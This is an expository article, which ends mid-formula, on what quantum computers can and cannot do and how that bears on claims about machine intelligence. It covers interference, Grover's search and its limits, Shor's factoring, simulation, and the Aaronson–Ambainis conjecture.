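# Quantum computation, intelligence and self-modification

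## What a quantum computer does, and why people link it to intelligence

A quantum computer stores information in quantum systems, such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits, and computes by manipulating their quantum states. Richard Feynman proposed the idea in the early 1980s, mainly as a way to simulate physics. Interest grew in the 1990s, when Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers and Lov Grover found one for search. Several laboratories now run small quantum computers. All other computers, including those that run today's AI systems, are classical, meaning that each bit in their memory is definitely 0 or 1 at any moment.

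People connect quantum computing with intelligence because machine intelligence seems to take a lot of computation. If quantum machines compute in a way that classical ones cannot, they might also think better, or bring us closer to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields. Some writers add that a quantum system could rewrite itself in ways an ordinary program cannot, or that the human brain already relies on quantum effects. How much of this is plausible depends on a few facts about quantum states, and a circuit with a single qubit can show most of them.

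### One qubit, two gates

The unit of quantum memory is the qubit, a system with two basic states, labelled 0 and 1. A bit is always in one of its two states, but a qubit can also be in a superposition of both, described by a pair of numbers (a, b), where a is the amplitude of 0 and b is the amplitude of 1. Amplitudes can be complex numbers, but positive and negative real numbers are enough to show the main effect. Measuring the qubit returns 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², so the two squares must add up to 1. De Wolf (2019) stresses in the lecture notes *Quantum Computing* that measurement also destroys the superposition. If the outcome is 0, the qubit is left in state 0 and the information in the amplitudes is lost.

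A gate changes the amplitudes without measuring anything. It multiplies the list of amplitudes by a fixed matrix that keeps their squares adding up to 1. Every such matrix has an inverse, so another gate can always undo the change. One of the most useful gates is the Hadamard gate, which turns (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2).

A qubit in state 0 has the pair of amplitudes (1, 0). One Hadamard gate changes the pair to (1/√2, 1/√2). A measurement now would return 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. If a second Hadamard gate follows with no measurement in between, the amplitude of 0 becomes (1/√2 + 1/√2)/√2 = 1, and the amplitude of 1 becomes (1/√2 − 1/√2)/√2 = 0. The qubit is back in state 0, and a measurement always returns 0.

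Tossing a coin a second time does not bring it back to heads, so something other than chance is at work. It helps to follow each route from the start to the final outcome and multiply the amplitudes along the way:

| Start → after gate 1 → after gate 2 | Amplitude of the route |
|---|---|
| 0 → 0 → 0 | 1/√2 × 1/√2 = +1/2 |
| 0 → 1 → 0 | 1/√2 × 1/√2 = +1/2 |
| 0 → 0 → 1 | 1/√2 × 1/√2 = +1/2 |
| 0 → 1 → 1 | 1/√2 × (−1/√2) = −1/2 |

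The amplitudes of the two routes that end in 0 add up to 1, and those of the two that end in 1 cancel. This adding and cancelling of amplitudes for different paths to the same outcome is called interference. Probabilities cannot cancel because they are never negative. *An Introduction to Quantum Machine Learning for Engineers* (2022) compares the circuit with a version in which a coin flip decides whether the qubit enters the second gate as a definite 0 or a definite 1. In that version, the final measurement gives 0 and 1 equally often. The superposition would also give 0 and 1 equally often if it were measured before the second gate, so the gate is needed to distinguish it from a coin flip.

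### Entanglement and decoherence

Two qubits have four basic states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, each with an amplitude. A controlled-NOT gate flips the second qubit if the first is 1. If the first qubit has just passed through a Hadamard gate and the second is in state 0, applying the controlled-NOT gate gives an amplitude of 1/√2 on 00, 1/√2 on 11 and zero on the other two states. Measuring either qubit then gives a random result, but measuring the other qubit afterwards always gives a matching one.

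This state cannot be produced by describing each qubit separately. If the first qubit had amplitudes (a, b) and the second had (c, d), the four joint amplitudes would be ac, ad, bc and bd. For ad to be zero, a or d must be zero. Then ac or bd is also zero, which contradicts the amplitude of 1/√2 on both 00 and 11. A state that cannot be split into separate parts is called entangled.

Placing a controlled-NOT gate between the two Hadamard gates of the earlier circuit makes the second qubit record the first qubit's value halfway through. The routes 0 → 0 → 1 and 0 → 1 → 1, which cancelled before, now end in different joint states, one with the second qubit at 0 and the other with it at 1. Amplitudes can cancel only if they belong to the same outcome, so these no longer do. All four joint outcomes have probability 1/4, and the first qubit again behaves like a coin. This happens even if nobody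 reads the record. De Wolf sets a version of this as an exercise to warn students about subroutines that leave data behind in memory.

A stray photon or a vibrating atom nearby can have the same effect as the second qubit. This is called decoherence, the loss of interference when a quantum system becomes correlated with its surroundings. It is the main practical obstacle to building quantum computers, because the surroundings can pick up a record of the system's state at any time.

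### Why it does not simply try every answer

Describing a register of n qubits takes 2^n amplitudes, one for each basic state. For 300 qubits that is about 2 × 10^90 numbers, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A circuit can also evaluate a function on all the basic states at once. Applying a Hadamard gate to each of n qubits that start at 0 puts them into an equal superposition of every n-bit string. A single run of a circuit that computes f then produces a state that contains f(z) for all 2^n inputs z.

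Measuring the superposition returns one string z, picked at random, together with its f(z), and everything else is lost. So a quantum computer can't simply try every answer in parallel and read off the best, as is popularly believed. Suppose f indicates whether a setting of 20 switches opens a lock, and only one setting does. The superposition holds all 1,048,576 results, but a measurement has only a one in 1,048,576 chance of returning the right setting, the same as guessing. De Wolf concludes that without interference, this parallelism gives no more than classical randomness does. Copying the state and measuring the copies isn't possible either, because no gate can copy an unknown quantum state.

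Needing 2^n numbers to describe a system also doesn't make it a powerful computer, since describing n coins that may be correlated with each other takes 2^n probabilities. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can cancel. Aaronson (2024), in *Quantum Computing: Between Hope and Hype*, compares designing a quantum algorithm to choreography, because the contributions to each wrong answer have to cancel while those to the right answer reinforce each other. The designer has to arrange this without knowing the right answer beforehand. Aaronson complains that people know how to do this in a way that vastly outperforms the best classical methods for only a few practical problems.

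One change to the two-Hadamard circuit gives a small example where this works. Suppose the input is two hidden bits, x₀ and x₁, and the task is to determine whether they are equal. Theorists often measure an algorithm by how many queries it makes, where a query is either a look at one piece of the input or a call to a function that checks a candidate answer. A classical computer needs two queries for this task, one per bit. The quantum circuit needs only one, placed between the Hadamard gates, which multiplies the amplitude of 0 by −1 if x₀ is 1, and the amplitude of 1 by −1 if x₁ is 1. If the bits are equal, the two amplitudes have the same sign and the circuit ends in 0, as before. If the bits differ, the amplitudes have opposite signs, so the contributions to 0 cancel instead and the circuit ends in 1.

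The single query shows whether the two bits are the same, but not what they are. If they are the same, the measurement doesn't show whether both are 0 or both are 1. Quantum algorithms are typically good at extracting one global fact about many values, but bad at listing the values.

Holevo's theorem, from 1973, sets a general limit on how much information can be read from qubits. If a sender encodes a message in n qubits and shares no entanglement with the receiver, no measurement can give the receiver more than n bits of information about the message. So for storing or sending data, n qubits do no better than n ordinary bits, despite having 2^n amplitudes. Entanglement shared in advance raises the limit to 2n bits. A simpler bound, which de Wolf credits to Nayak, applies to recovering a whole message. If 20 random bits are encoded in 10 qubits, by any method, the average chance of recovering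 the whole string is at most 2^10/2^20, or about one in a thousand. A receiver given 10 of the bits would have the same chance by guessing the other 10.

### Easy problems and hard ones

Theorists describe what quantum computers are good for by sorting yes-or-no problems into classes, based on how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length n of the input. "Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Exponential growth is much faster. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30.

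- P holds the problems that a classical computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP holds the problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that a classical computer can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability is the standard example: given a logical formula, is there an assignment of true and false to its variables that makes it true? Finding one may be hard, but checking a proposed one is easy.
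- NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Every problem in NP translates into each of them in polynomial time, so a fast method for one would be a fast method for all. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and so is the yes-or-no form of the travelling salesman problem.
- BQP holds the problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. The 1/3 is arbitrary, since repeating the run and taking a majority vote makes the error as small as one likes.

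Some relations between these classes have been proved. P lies inside BQP, because quantum gates can carry out any classical computation. BQP lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems that a classical computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Bernstein and Vazirani proved this using the method of the route table above. A classical computer can compute the amplitude of each route separately, add it to a running total and reuse the memory for the next one. The number of routes grows exponentially, so this can be too slow to be practical, but the computer never has to store 2^n amplitudes. Part of Feynman's argument for quantum computers was that a classical machine could not store that many, and de Wolf notes that this was not quite right.

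A counting argument shows that quantum computers can speed up only a tiny minority of all possible problems. There are 2^(2^n) yes-or-no functions of n bits and far fewer small circuits, so almost all of these functions need on the order of 2^n/n gates, even on a quantum computer. This rules out a universal speedup, but the problems people care about are also a tiny and untypical minority, so we can infer little from it about any particular task.

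Most researchers believe that BQP contains problems no classical computer can solve in polynomial time, with factoring as the leading candidate. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P differs from PSPACE, which has been an open question since the 1960s. Most also believe that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Their main evidence is a theorem about algorithms that use the checking function only as a black box. A quantum algorithm of this kind needs at least roughly the square root of the number of checks that a classical search needs, and Grover's algorithm reaches that limit. An algorithm that used the structure of the formula could in principle do better, but no known algorithm of this kind solves satisfiability in general much faster than brute force, on either a classical or a quantum computer.

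*The Acrobatics of BQP* (Aaronson, Ingram and Kretschmer, 2021) lists both questions as still open after three decades. It constructs an oracle, an imaginary black box that every machine may query, for which P equals NP but BQP is larger than both. With that oracle, quantum computers keep an advantage over classical ones even though P equals NP. The same need not be true in the real world, because complexity theorists have found classes that are equal even though some oracle separates them. An oracle result mainly shows which styles of proof cannot settle a question.

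### Four claims about intelligence

The most common claim is that quantum machines would reason or learn much faster than classical ones. It has some initial appeal because much reasoning looks like search through candidate answers, and machine learning consists largely of optimisation and algebra on long lists of numbers. How much faster they would be depends largely on the kind of speedup. A quadratic speedup turns T steps into about √T, so a trillion steps become a million. An exponential speedup turns a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem into one that grows only as a power of that size. Aaronson expects quadratic speedups to be typical in optimisation and machine learning. Known exponential speedups tend to need some regularity in the input, such as a hidden period, that interference can exploit. Whether the tasks that make up thinking have the right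 kind of regularity is a separate question.

A bolder claim is that quantum machines would compute what no ordinary machine can. Sometimes this only means solving problems that would take a classical computer longer than the age of the universe, which is the speed claim again. Taken strictly, it means hypercomputation, which is computing a function that no Turing machine can compute. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a program with unlimited time and memory, and even it cannot decide for every program whether that program will ever stop. Standard quantum circuits are not hypercomputers, because a classical program can calculate the same probabilities by adding up the routes. Hypercomputation would therefore need some extra resource. One suggestion is that a single qubit might hold unlimited information, because an amplitude can have infinitely many digits. Holevo's theorem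 is a problem for this suggestion, because it implies that measuring a qubit yields at most one bit.

In self-modification, a system changes the program or internal state that determines its later behaviour. Classical programs can already edit their own code and run the result. Some people claim that quantum mechanics would permit new kinds of self-modification. For example, qubits could hold a program as a superposition of several programs, which gates then transform without any one of them ever being the definite version. Such a system could not inspect itself freely, because measuring the program can change it, and keeping a record of the intermediate steps can spoil the interference. Quanta Magazine's *To Move Fast, Quantum Maze Solvers Must Forget the Past* describes a quantum algorithm that gets through a certain mathematical maze exponentially faster than any classical one but retains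 no trace of its route. Matthew Coudron and two colleagues have proved that no algorithm in a broad class of similarly fast ones can find a path through that maze. The lack of a record may not matter for solving a maze, but a self-improving system would presumably need to keep track of its changes.

The last claim is that a machine must use quantum effects to match the brain, because brains already depend on them. Roger Penrose is its best-known defender. The premise is trivially true in one sense, because all chemistry is quantum mechanical, including the chemistry of a laptop. But the argument works only if interference or entanglement lasts long enough in warm, wet tissue, despite decoherence, to affect what a person thinks. Even then, the conclusion would not follow directly, because a classical computer can reproduce the outcome probabilities of any standard quantum circuit, given enough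 time. If the brain worked like such a circuit, that would show at most that classical imitations are slow. To show that they are impossible, the brain would also have to be a hypercomputer.

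## Searching for an answer: the quadratic speedup and its limit

Search is the easiest place to test the claim that quantum machines would think faster. A mathematician searches for a proof, a planner for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, a chess player for a move, and a programmer for a program that passes its tests. Recognising a good answer to these problems is usually much easier than finding one.

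In the simplest version of the search problem, exactly one of N candidates is right, and a function checks one candidate per query. Nothing else about the candidates helps identify the right one. A classical computer can only try them one after another, which takes about N/2 queries on average. *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Grover, 1996) gives a quantum algorithm that takes on the order of √N queries. Grover's example is a phone directory in random order, but the candidates don't have to be stored in memory, as long as a circuit can check them.

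### Grover's algorithm

The algorithm first puts a register of qubits into an equal superposition of all N candidates, so that each has amplitude 1/√N. It then repeats a round of two steps:

1. It runs the checking function on the superposition and multiplies the amplitude of the right candidate by −1. This takes one query.
2. It reflects every amplitude about the mean. If the mean of the N amplitudes is m, an amplitude a becomes 2m − a, so an amplitude that lay below the mean now lies equally far above it.

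The sign flip by itself changes no probabilities, because squaring removes the sign. The reflection turns the difference in sign into a difference in size. It needs no query. It applies a Hadamard gate to each qubit, flips the sign of every basic state except the one with all zeros, and then applies a Hadamard gate to each qubit again.

With four candidates, one round is enough. Suppose the third is right:

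| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After the sign flip | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| After the reflection | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After the flip, the mean amplitude is 1/4, so the amplitude of each of the three wrong candidates becomes 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0 and that of the right one becomes 2 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 1. A measurement then returns candidate 3 with certainty. A classical computer that makes one query and then guesses is right half the time.

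When N is large, the flip barely moves the mean, so the first round raises the right candidate's amplitude from 1/√N to about 3/√N. Each further round adds about 2/√N at first. The speedup is quadratic because the probability of measuring the right candidate is the square of its amplitude. After k rounds, that probability is roughly 4k²/N, compared with k/N after k classical queries.

Boyer, Brassard and colleagues (1996), in *Tight bounds on quantum searching*, worked out the exact formula. If θ is the angle whose sine is 1/√N, the right candidate's amplitude after k rounds is sin((2k + 1)θ). For large N this comes closest to 1 after about (π/4)√N rounds. The lock with 20 switches from the previous section has 2^20 settings and takes 804 rounds. For N = 2^40, the algorithm needs about 820,000 queries, against a classical average of about 5.5 × 10^11. (Boyer and colleagues count two look-ups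 per round, because the circuit also has to erase its working after each check. The figures here count the pair as one query.)

Running the algorithm for longer than this lowers the chance of success, because the sine passes its peak and falls again. Twice the ideal number of rounds leaves almost no chance. The right number also depends on how many solutions there are. If four settings opened the lock instead of one, 804 rounds would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding one of them. A reasoner rarely knows in advance how many good answers exist, but Boyer and colleagues found a method that works without this knowledge. It picks the number of rounds at random from a range that grows after each failure. With t solutions it still takes on the order of √(N/t) rounds, less than four times as many as if t were known.

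### Why no quantum algorithm does better

Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1996) that any quantum computer needs on the order of √N queries for unstructured search. Their argument compares two runs of the same algorithm, one where the checking function rejects every candidate and one where it accepts only a single candidate y. An algorithm that can find y must end these runs in clearly different states, because no measurement reliably distinguishes two states that are nearly the same.

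The two runs start in the same state. All gates other than the queries are identical in both runs, and gates preserve the distance between states, so only a query can increase the distance between the runs. A query can do this only through the amplitude a that the algorithm has placed on y at that moment. Flipping the sign of a moves the state by a distance of 2|a|.

The algorithm doesn't know where y is, so it has to spread its amplitude around. At each query, the squared amplitudes on all N candidates add up to at most 1. Over T queries they add up to at most T, and an average candidate gets only T/N of that. Zalka, in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, gives a short version of the remaining steps:

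- For a given y, the final distance between the runs is at most the sum of the T separate shifts. The square of a sum of T numbers is at most T times the sum of their squares, so the squared distance is at most 4T times the total squared amplitude that the queries placed on y.
- Adding this up over all N choices of y gives at most 4T × T = 4T².
- To succeed with certainty whichever candidate is right, the squared distances must add up to about 2N or more. So 4T² must be at least about 2N, and T at least about √(N/2).

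For N = 2^40 this gives a minimum of about 741,000 queries, not far below Grover's 820,000. Zalka closed the gap by showing that no quantum algorithm using up to about (π/4)√N queries has a better chance of success than Grover's with the same number. Measuring partway through and adapting to the result doesn't help either, because an equivalent circuit can postpone every measurement to the end without extra queries.

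The theorem applies only to search with a black-box checking function, and some other black-box questions allow larger gains. Microsoft describes a proof by Robin Kothari, Scott Aaronson and two colleagues that the best possible speedup for unstructured problems is a fourth power, from T⁴ queries to T, which is still far from exponential. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that many of the largest known speedups, including Shor's for factoring, depend on a promise that only a tiny fraction of inputs satisfy. They also cite an exception, a search problem devised by Yamakawa and Zhandry for which a quantum algorithm needs exponentially fewer queries even though the black box is random.

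### Many machines at once

A classical search split among p computers finishes p times faster, because each computer checks only N/p of the N candidates. Quantum computers can divide the candidates in the same way, but each needs about (π/4)√(N/p) rounds, so the search finishes only √p times faster.

Zalka proved that entangling the machines can't improve on this. With p machines querying at every step, the squared amplitudes add up to p per step instead of 1, and the bound of 4T² rises to 4pT². The bound must still reach about 2N, so T can fall by at most a factor of √p.

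This matters in any comparison with large classical computers, which work in parallel. For N = 2^40, one quantum computer needs about 670,000 times fewer queries than one classical computer. With 2^20 machines (about a million) on each side, each quantum machine runs 804 rounds and each classical machine makes about 524,000 queries on average, so the advantage shrinks to a factor of about 650. If each quantum query is also much slower than a classical one, even that advantage may disappear.

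*Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* looks for savings in the details.

The gain that this 2026 paper reports for a hybrid parallel scheme is real, but it is in a lower-order term, so it matters less as N grows. The paper also notes that any further speedup requires changing the problem, for example by asking for only part of the right candidate's address.

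### Twice the depth

Suppose a planner has 10 options at each step. A classical computer can check all million six-step plans with a million queries. Grover's algorithm can search all 10^12 twelve-step plans with slightly fewer. In general, a tree with b options per step and d steps has b^d complete paths, and Grover's algorithm needs about b^(d/2) queries to search them, so it can search about twice as deep as a classical computer with the same number of queries.

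The number of queries still grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Each further step multiplies it by √10, or about 3.2, instead of 10, and finding a 40-step plan would take nearly 10^20 queries. The optimality theorem rules out repeating the trick to double the depth again. The same arithmetic holds for a system that searches blindly for improvements to its own program.

### When a good guess beats a quantum search

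People and good programs seldom search blindly. Suppose there are 10^12 candidates, and a classical heuristic proposes the right one once in every 10,000 attempts on average. Grover's algorithm, applied to the whole space, needs about 785,000 queries. The classical search needs fewer because its heuristic uses some knowledge of the problem.

A quantum computer can often use the same knowledge through amplitude amplification, a generalisation of Grover's algorithm. The heuristic, written as a quantum circuit, replaces the Hadamard gates that created the equal superposition. The right answer then starts with an amplitude of √p instead of 1/√N, where p is the heuristic's chance of success. Each round carries out the reflection by running the heuristic backwards and then forwards. Montanaro (2015) notes in *Quantum walk speedup of backtracking algorithms* that amplitude amplification reduces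 about 1/p repetitions to about 1/√p and speeds up a well-known randomised algorithm for satisfiability. In the example, 10,000 attempts become about 80 rounds.

The quadratic speedup helps less when the reasoner has a better heuristic. Amplification reduces the number of attempts by a factor of about a million when p is 10^−12, but only by a factor of about a hundred when p is 1/10,000. If the heuristic is right one time in four, a classical computer needs four attempts on average and a quantum computer needs one round.

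Many heuristics build an answer step by step instead of guessing it whole. A sudoku solver, for example, can fill in one square at a time and abandon a partial grid as soon as a digit repeats in a row. This method, called backtracking, explores a tree of partial solutions, and each early failure removes a whole branch. The standard backtracking method for satisfiability, DPLL, underlies many of the best practical solvers.

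Pruning of this kind can easily outperform Grover's algorithm. A problem with 100 true-or-false variables has 2^100 assignments, so Grover's algorithm would need about 2^50, or 10^15, queries. If backtracking leaves a tree of 2^40 partial solutions, a classical computer finishes after about 10^12 tests. Backtracking needs fewer tests than Grover's algorithm needs queries whenever its tree is smaller than the square root of the number of assignments.

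Grover's algorithm can't search the pruned tree directly, because there is no numbered list of its branches until the search has explored them. Montanaro's algorithm avoids the need for a list by using a quantum walk, in which amplitude spreads from the root along the branches. At each partial solution, the circuit needs only the test for failure and the heuristic's choice of which variable to set next to perform a small Grover-like reflection on that partial solution and its immediate extensions. It does this at many places in the tree at once. If the classical tree has T vertices and the problem has n variables, the quantum algorithm needs on the order of √T × n^(3/2) × log n tests. In the example, if the hidden constant is 1, that is about 7 × 10^9 tests, roughly 150 times fewer than the classical search needs, rather than a million times fewer.

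The result applies to any heuristic that chooses its next step from the current partial solution alone. A solver that records why one branch failed and uses that information in another doesn't fit this form as it stands. A classical solver that finds a solution early can also stop after exploring a small part of the tree, but the running time of Montanaro's algorithm depends on the size of the whole tree. Jarret and Wan (2017), in *Improved quantum backtracking algorithms using effective resistance estimates*, made the search faster, including for trees with several solutions.

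Averaging over instances can make the quantum speedup look exponential. Suppose that hard instances take 2^n steps on a classical computer and 2^(n/2) on a quantum one, but only one instance in 2^(n/2) is hard and the rest are trivial. The classical average is about 2^(n/2) steps, while the quantum average stays small, even though no single instance gains more than a square root. Montanaro calls this distribution contrived and proves a similar result for a somewhat less artificial mix of satisfiability problems. He doubts, however, that the difficulty of natural problems varies in the way such a result requires.

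### Games

A search has a different structure when an opponent also chooses moves. In a game without draws where every non-final position offers two moves, a position is a win for the player to move unless both moves lead to a win for the opponent. A NAND gate follows the same rule, since it outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Finding the winner under perfect play therefore means evaluating a tree of NAND gates from the N final positions back to the start. *A nearly optimal discrete query quantum algorithm for evaluating NAND formulas* (Ambainis, 2007) describes the same tree as alternating layers of OR and AND, with OR for one player's moves and AND for the other's; Grover's problem is the case with a single OR.

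A classical program can skip some final positions, because once it has found one winning move it doesn't need to examine the other. If it chooses at random which move to examine first, it has to examine about N^0.753 of the N final positions, and no classical randomised method does better. Farhi, Goldstone and Gutmann reduced this to about √N in *A Quantum Algorithm for the Hamiltonian NAND Tree*.

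Their algorithm attaches the tree to the middle of a long line of sites and sends a quantum wave along the line. At one particular energy, the wave passes the tree if its value is 1 and bounces back if its value is 0. A wave with a sharply defined energy has to be long, and a length of about √N is enough here, so the running time is also about √N. Their model builds the input into the physical forces on the system instead of using ordinary queries. *Discrete-query quantum algorithm for NAND trees* shows how to convert the algorithm to ordinary queries with a small overhead, and Ambainis removed that overhead for balanced trees.

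For a game of 40 moves, N is 2^40. The classical method examines about 1.2 billion final positions, and the quantum method makes about a million queries. With the same effort, the quantum method searches about one and a half times as deep, rather than twice, because the classical method already saves so much work by skipping moves. If the tree has a fixed number of levels and very many moves at each, classical methods lose most of this saving and the full quadratic speedup returns. *Quantum Algorithms* (2008) reports a similar improvement for trees in which the final positions have scores instead of wins and losses.

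All these figures assume that the players know only the game's tree of positions, but chess players know much more. With 35 legal moves per position, a search ten moves deep has about 2.8 × 10^15 final positions, and a quantum search would need roughly the square root of that number of queries, about 50 million. A player without a quantum computer who can safely dismiss all but five moves each time has fewer than 10 million final positions to examine. A quantum search of that smaller tree would need only a few thousand queries, if its circuit could also reproduce the player's judgement.

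## Exponential speedups and the structure they need

Grover's algorithm leaves an exponentially hard problem exponentially hard. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, the most famous one that does much better, factors a number by finding a hidden period. The number 15 is small enough to factor this way by hand.

### Factoring 15

Choose a base that shares no factor with 15, such as 7, and note the remainder that each power of 7 leaves on division by 15:

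| Exponent x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 7^x | 1 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 13 |

The remainders repeat with period 4. Since 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, 15 divides 7⁴ − 1, which equals (7² − 1)(7² + 1), or 48 × 50. But 15 divides neither 48 nor 50, so each must contain one of 15's prime factors. Euclid's method for greatest common divisors, which is fast even for huge numbers, finds these factors as gcd(7² − 1, 15) = 3 and gcd(7² + 1, 15) = 5.

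Some bases fail, such as 14. Its powers leave the remainders 1, 14, 1, 14, so the period is 2 and the two brackets are 13 and 15. Their greatest common divisors with 15 are 1 and 15, the trivial factors. Six of the eight numbers below 15 that share no factor with it work. For any odd number with at least two different prime factors, at least half of the bases work, so a few random tries are usually enough.

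Finding the period is the only step that needs a quantum computer. A classical computer can do the rest quickly. If the number to be factored has 600 digits, the period can have hundreds of digits too, so listing remainders until they repeat would take far too long.

The quantum circuit has one register for the exponent x and another for the remainder. Suppose the first has four qubits, so that x runs from 0 to 15. The step then goes as follows:

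1. Hadamard gates put the first register into an equal superposition of all 16 exponents. An arithmetic circuit, run once, writes the remainder of 7^x into the second register.
2. A measurement of the second register returns one of the four remainders, say 7. This leaves the first register in a superposition of 1, 5, 9 and 13, each with amplitude 1/2. Measuring it now would give one of these four at random. With a large number, a rerun would almost never produce the same remainder again, so there would be nothing to compare the result with.
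3. A set of gates called the quantum Fourier transform acts on the first register instead. Each exponent x in the superposition now contributes to the amplitude of every possible outcome k. The contributions are complex numbers of equal size, which one can picture as arrows, and the arrow for x has turned by kx/16 of a full circle.

For k = 4, the four arrows have turned by 4/16, 20/16, 36/16 and 52/16 of a circle. Apart from whole turns, each is a quarter turn, so the arrows point the same way and add up. For k = 2, they have turned by 2/16, 10/16, 18/16 and 26/16, so they form two opposite pairs and cancel. Only the outcomes 0, 4, 8 and 12 remain, each with probability 1/4.

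Dividing the outcome by 16 gives 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The denominator of 1/4 and 3/4 is the period. The fraction 1/2 suggests a period of 2, which a quick check rules out, and 0 gives no information, so about half of the runs succeed. If the remainder in step 2 had been 4 instead of 7, the exponents would have been 2, 6, 10 and 14. All four arrows for a given k would then have turned by the same extra amount. This would not have changed the probabilities, which depend on the spacing of the exponents but not on where they start.

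Grover's algorithm has to increase a single amplitude out of N. In Shor's algorithm, the pattern repeats throughout the table of remainders, so a quarter of all the exponents reinforce the same few outcomes after one evaluation.

Theorists have proved that quantum computers need exponentially fewer queries than classical ones to find the period of a function inside a black box. For factoring, the speedup is measured only against the best known classical method, the number field sieve. The sieve's running time grows faster than any power of the number of digits, while that of Shor's algorithm grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits.

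Periodic inputs are extremely rare. Of the 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, fewer than 2^501 repeat with a period of 500 or less, so the chance that a random string does is less than one in 2^499.

### Simulating matter and fitting polynomials

Simulating physics, the use Feynman originally proposed for a quantum computer, doesn't need a hidden period. For a chain of 50 atoms that each behave like a tiny magnet pointing up or down, a direct classical simulation has to update 2^50 (about 10^15) amplitudes at every time step, while a quantum computer needs only 50 qubits.

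Seth Lloyd showed in *Universal Quantum Simulators* (1996) how to make the qubits evolve as the atoms would. Physical forces mostly act between a few particles at a time, so the law that governs the chain is a sum of small terms, one for each pair of neighbours. The computer applies each term in turn for a very short time, then repeats the sequence. One pass takes about 50 operations on pairs of qubits. Applying the terms in turn causes an error because the real forces act simultaneously, but halving the time step roughly halves the error.

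This is efficient because the forces are local. Each run still ends in a measurement, so estimating quantities such as the energy or the magnetisation takes many runs. Chemists often want the state of lowest energy, which can be hard to find even for a quantum computer unless it starts from a good guess. Classical approximations also work well for many molecules and materials, particularly when their parts are weakly entangled, so the exponential advantage is most plausible for strongly entangled systems.

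Optimisation, which means finding the best plan or design under many constraints, looks more like everyday thinking than factoring or simulation does. In *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2025), Stephen Jordan and colleagues proposed a quantum algorithm for some structured cases. Their main example is finding a polynomial that takes permitted values at as many points as possible. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime p. There are p − 1 points, half of the possible values are permitted at each one, and the polynomial has about p/10 coefficients to choose.

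A simple classical method chooses coefficients that satisfy a tenth of the constraints and, by chance, half of the others, for a total of 55%. The quantum algorithm satisfies about 72%, which none of the classical algorithms that Jordan and colleagues considered can match in polynomial time.

The quantum algorithm prepares a superposition in which better solutions have larger amplitudes. A Fourier transform turns the task of preparing this state into a decoding problem, which means finding the errors in a garbled message. Decoding is hard in general, but this problem uses the Reed–Solomon code, which is also used in CDs and QR codes and has had fast decoders for decades.

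Jordan and colleagues also tried problems without this algebraic structure, where each constraint involves only a few variables. They built an instance on which decoded quantum interferometry beat general-purpose heuristics such as simulated annealing, but a classical solver tailored to the instance beat both. The method is therefore a candidate for an exponential speedup in optimisation, but the best evidence for it comes from a problem with a lot of algebraic structure. Nobody has proved that a classical algorithm can't match it on that problem.

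### Functions defined on every input

Limits on queries are much easier to prove than limits on running time. Suppose a quantum algorithm makes T queries to a string of bits and correctly answers a yes-or-no question about it for every possible string, including those with no periodicity or other special structure. Robert Beals and four colleagues proved in 1998 that a classical algorithm can answer the same question with on the order of T⁶ queries.

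The proof uses an input with the largest possible number of separate groups of bits such that flipping any one group changes the answer. If there are b groups, a quantum algorithm has to detect whether any of them has been flipped. This is a search problem, so it takes at least about √b queries. A classical algorithm never needs more than about b³ queries, which is the sixth power of √b.

Robin Kothari, Scott Aaronson and their colleagues later lowered the limit from T⁶ to T⁴. Their proof builds on a 2019 theorem by Hao Huang about how sensitive such functions are to single bits. The exponent can't go lower, because Andris Ambainis and colleagues had already constructed a function with a gap of almost exactly the fourth power. Ignoring constant factors, 100 quantum queries can replace at most about 100 million classical ones.

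The theorem doesn't apply to a quantum algorithm that gives clear answers on 90% of inputs and says yes or no almost at random on the rest, because such an algorithm doesn't compute any function on every input. It also doesn't need its inputs to satisfy a rare promise, as Shor's algorithm does. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that algorithms of this kind can't have an exponential advantage either, and the conjecture stayed open from 2008 until November 2026.

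### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

Aaronson and Ambainis turned the question into one about polynomials. A query multiplies each amplitude by a factor that depends on a single input bit, so after T queries every amplitude is a polynomial of degree at most T in the input bits. The probability that the algorithm answers yes is a sum of squared magnitudes of amplitudes, so it is a polynomial p of degree at most 2T whose value is between 0 and 1 on every input.

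Two quantities describe how p behaves on random inputs. Its variance, Var(p), is the average squared distance between p and its mean. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in p when that bit flips. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example with four bits:

p = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes p by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ always changes p by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes p by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is half of 0.2², or 0.02. The same goes for x₂. The mean of p is 0.45 and its variance is 0.0725.

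The conjecture was that a polynomial of low degree whose values stay between 0 and 1 always has a variable with substantial influence, unless it is nearly constant. Turturean (2026), in *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, gives the bound

largest influence ≥ c × Var(p)^(5/2) / d⁶,

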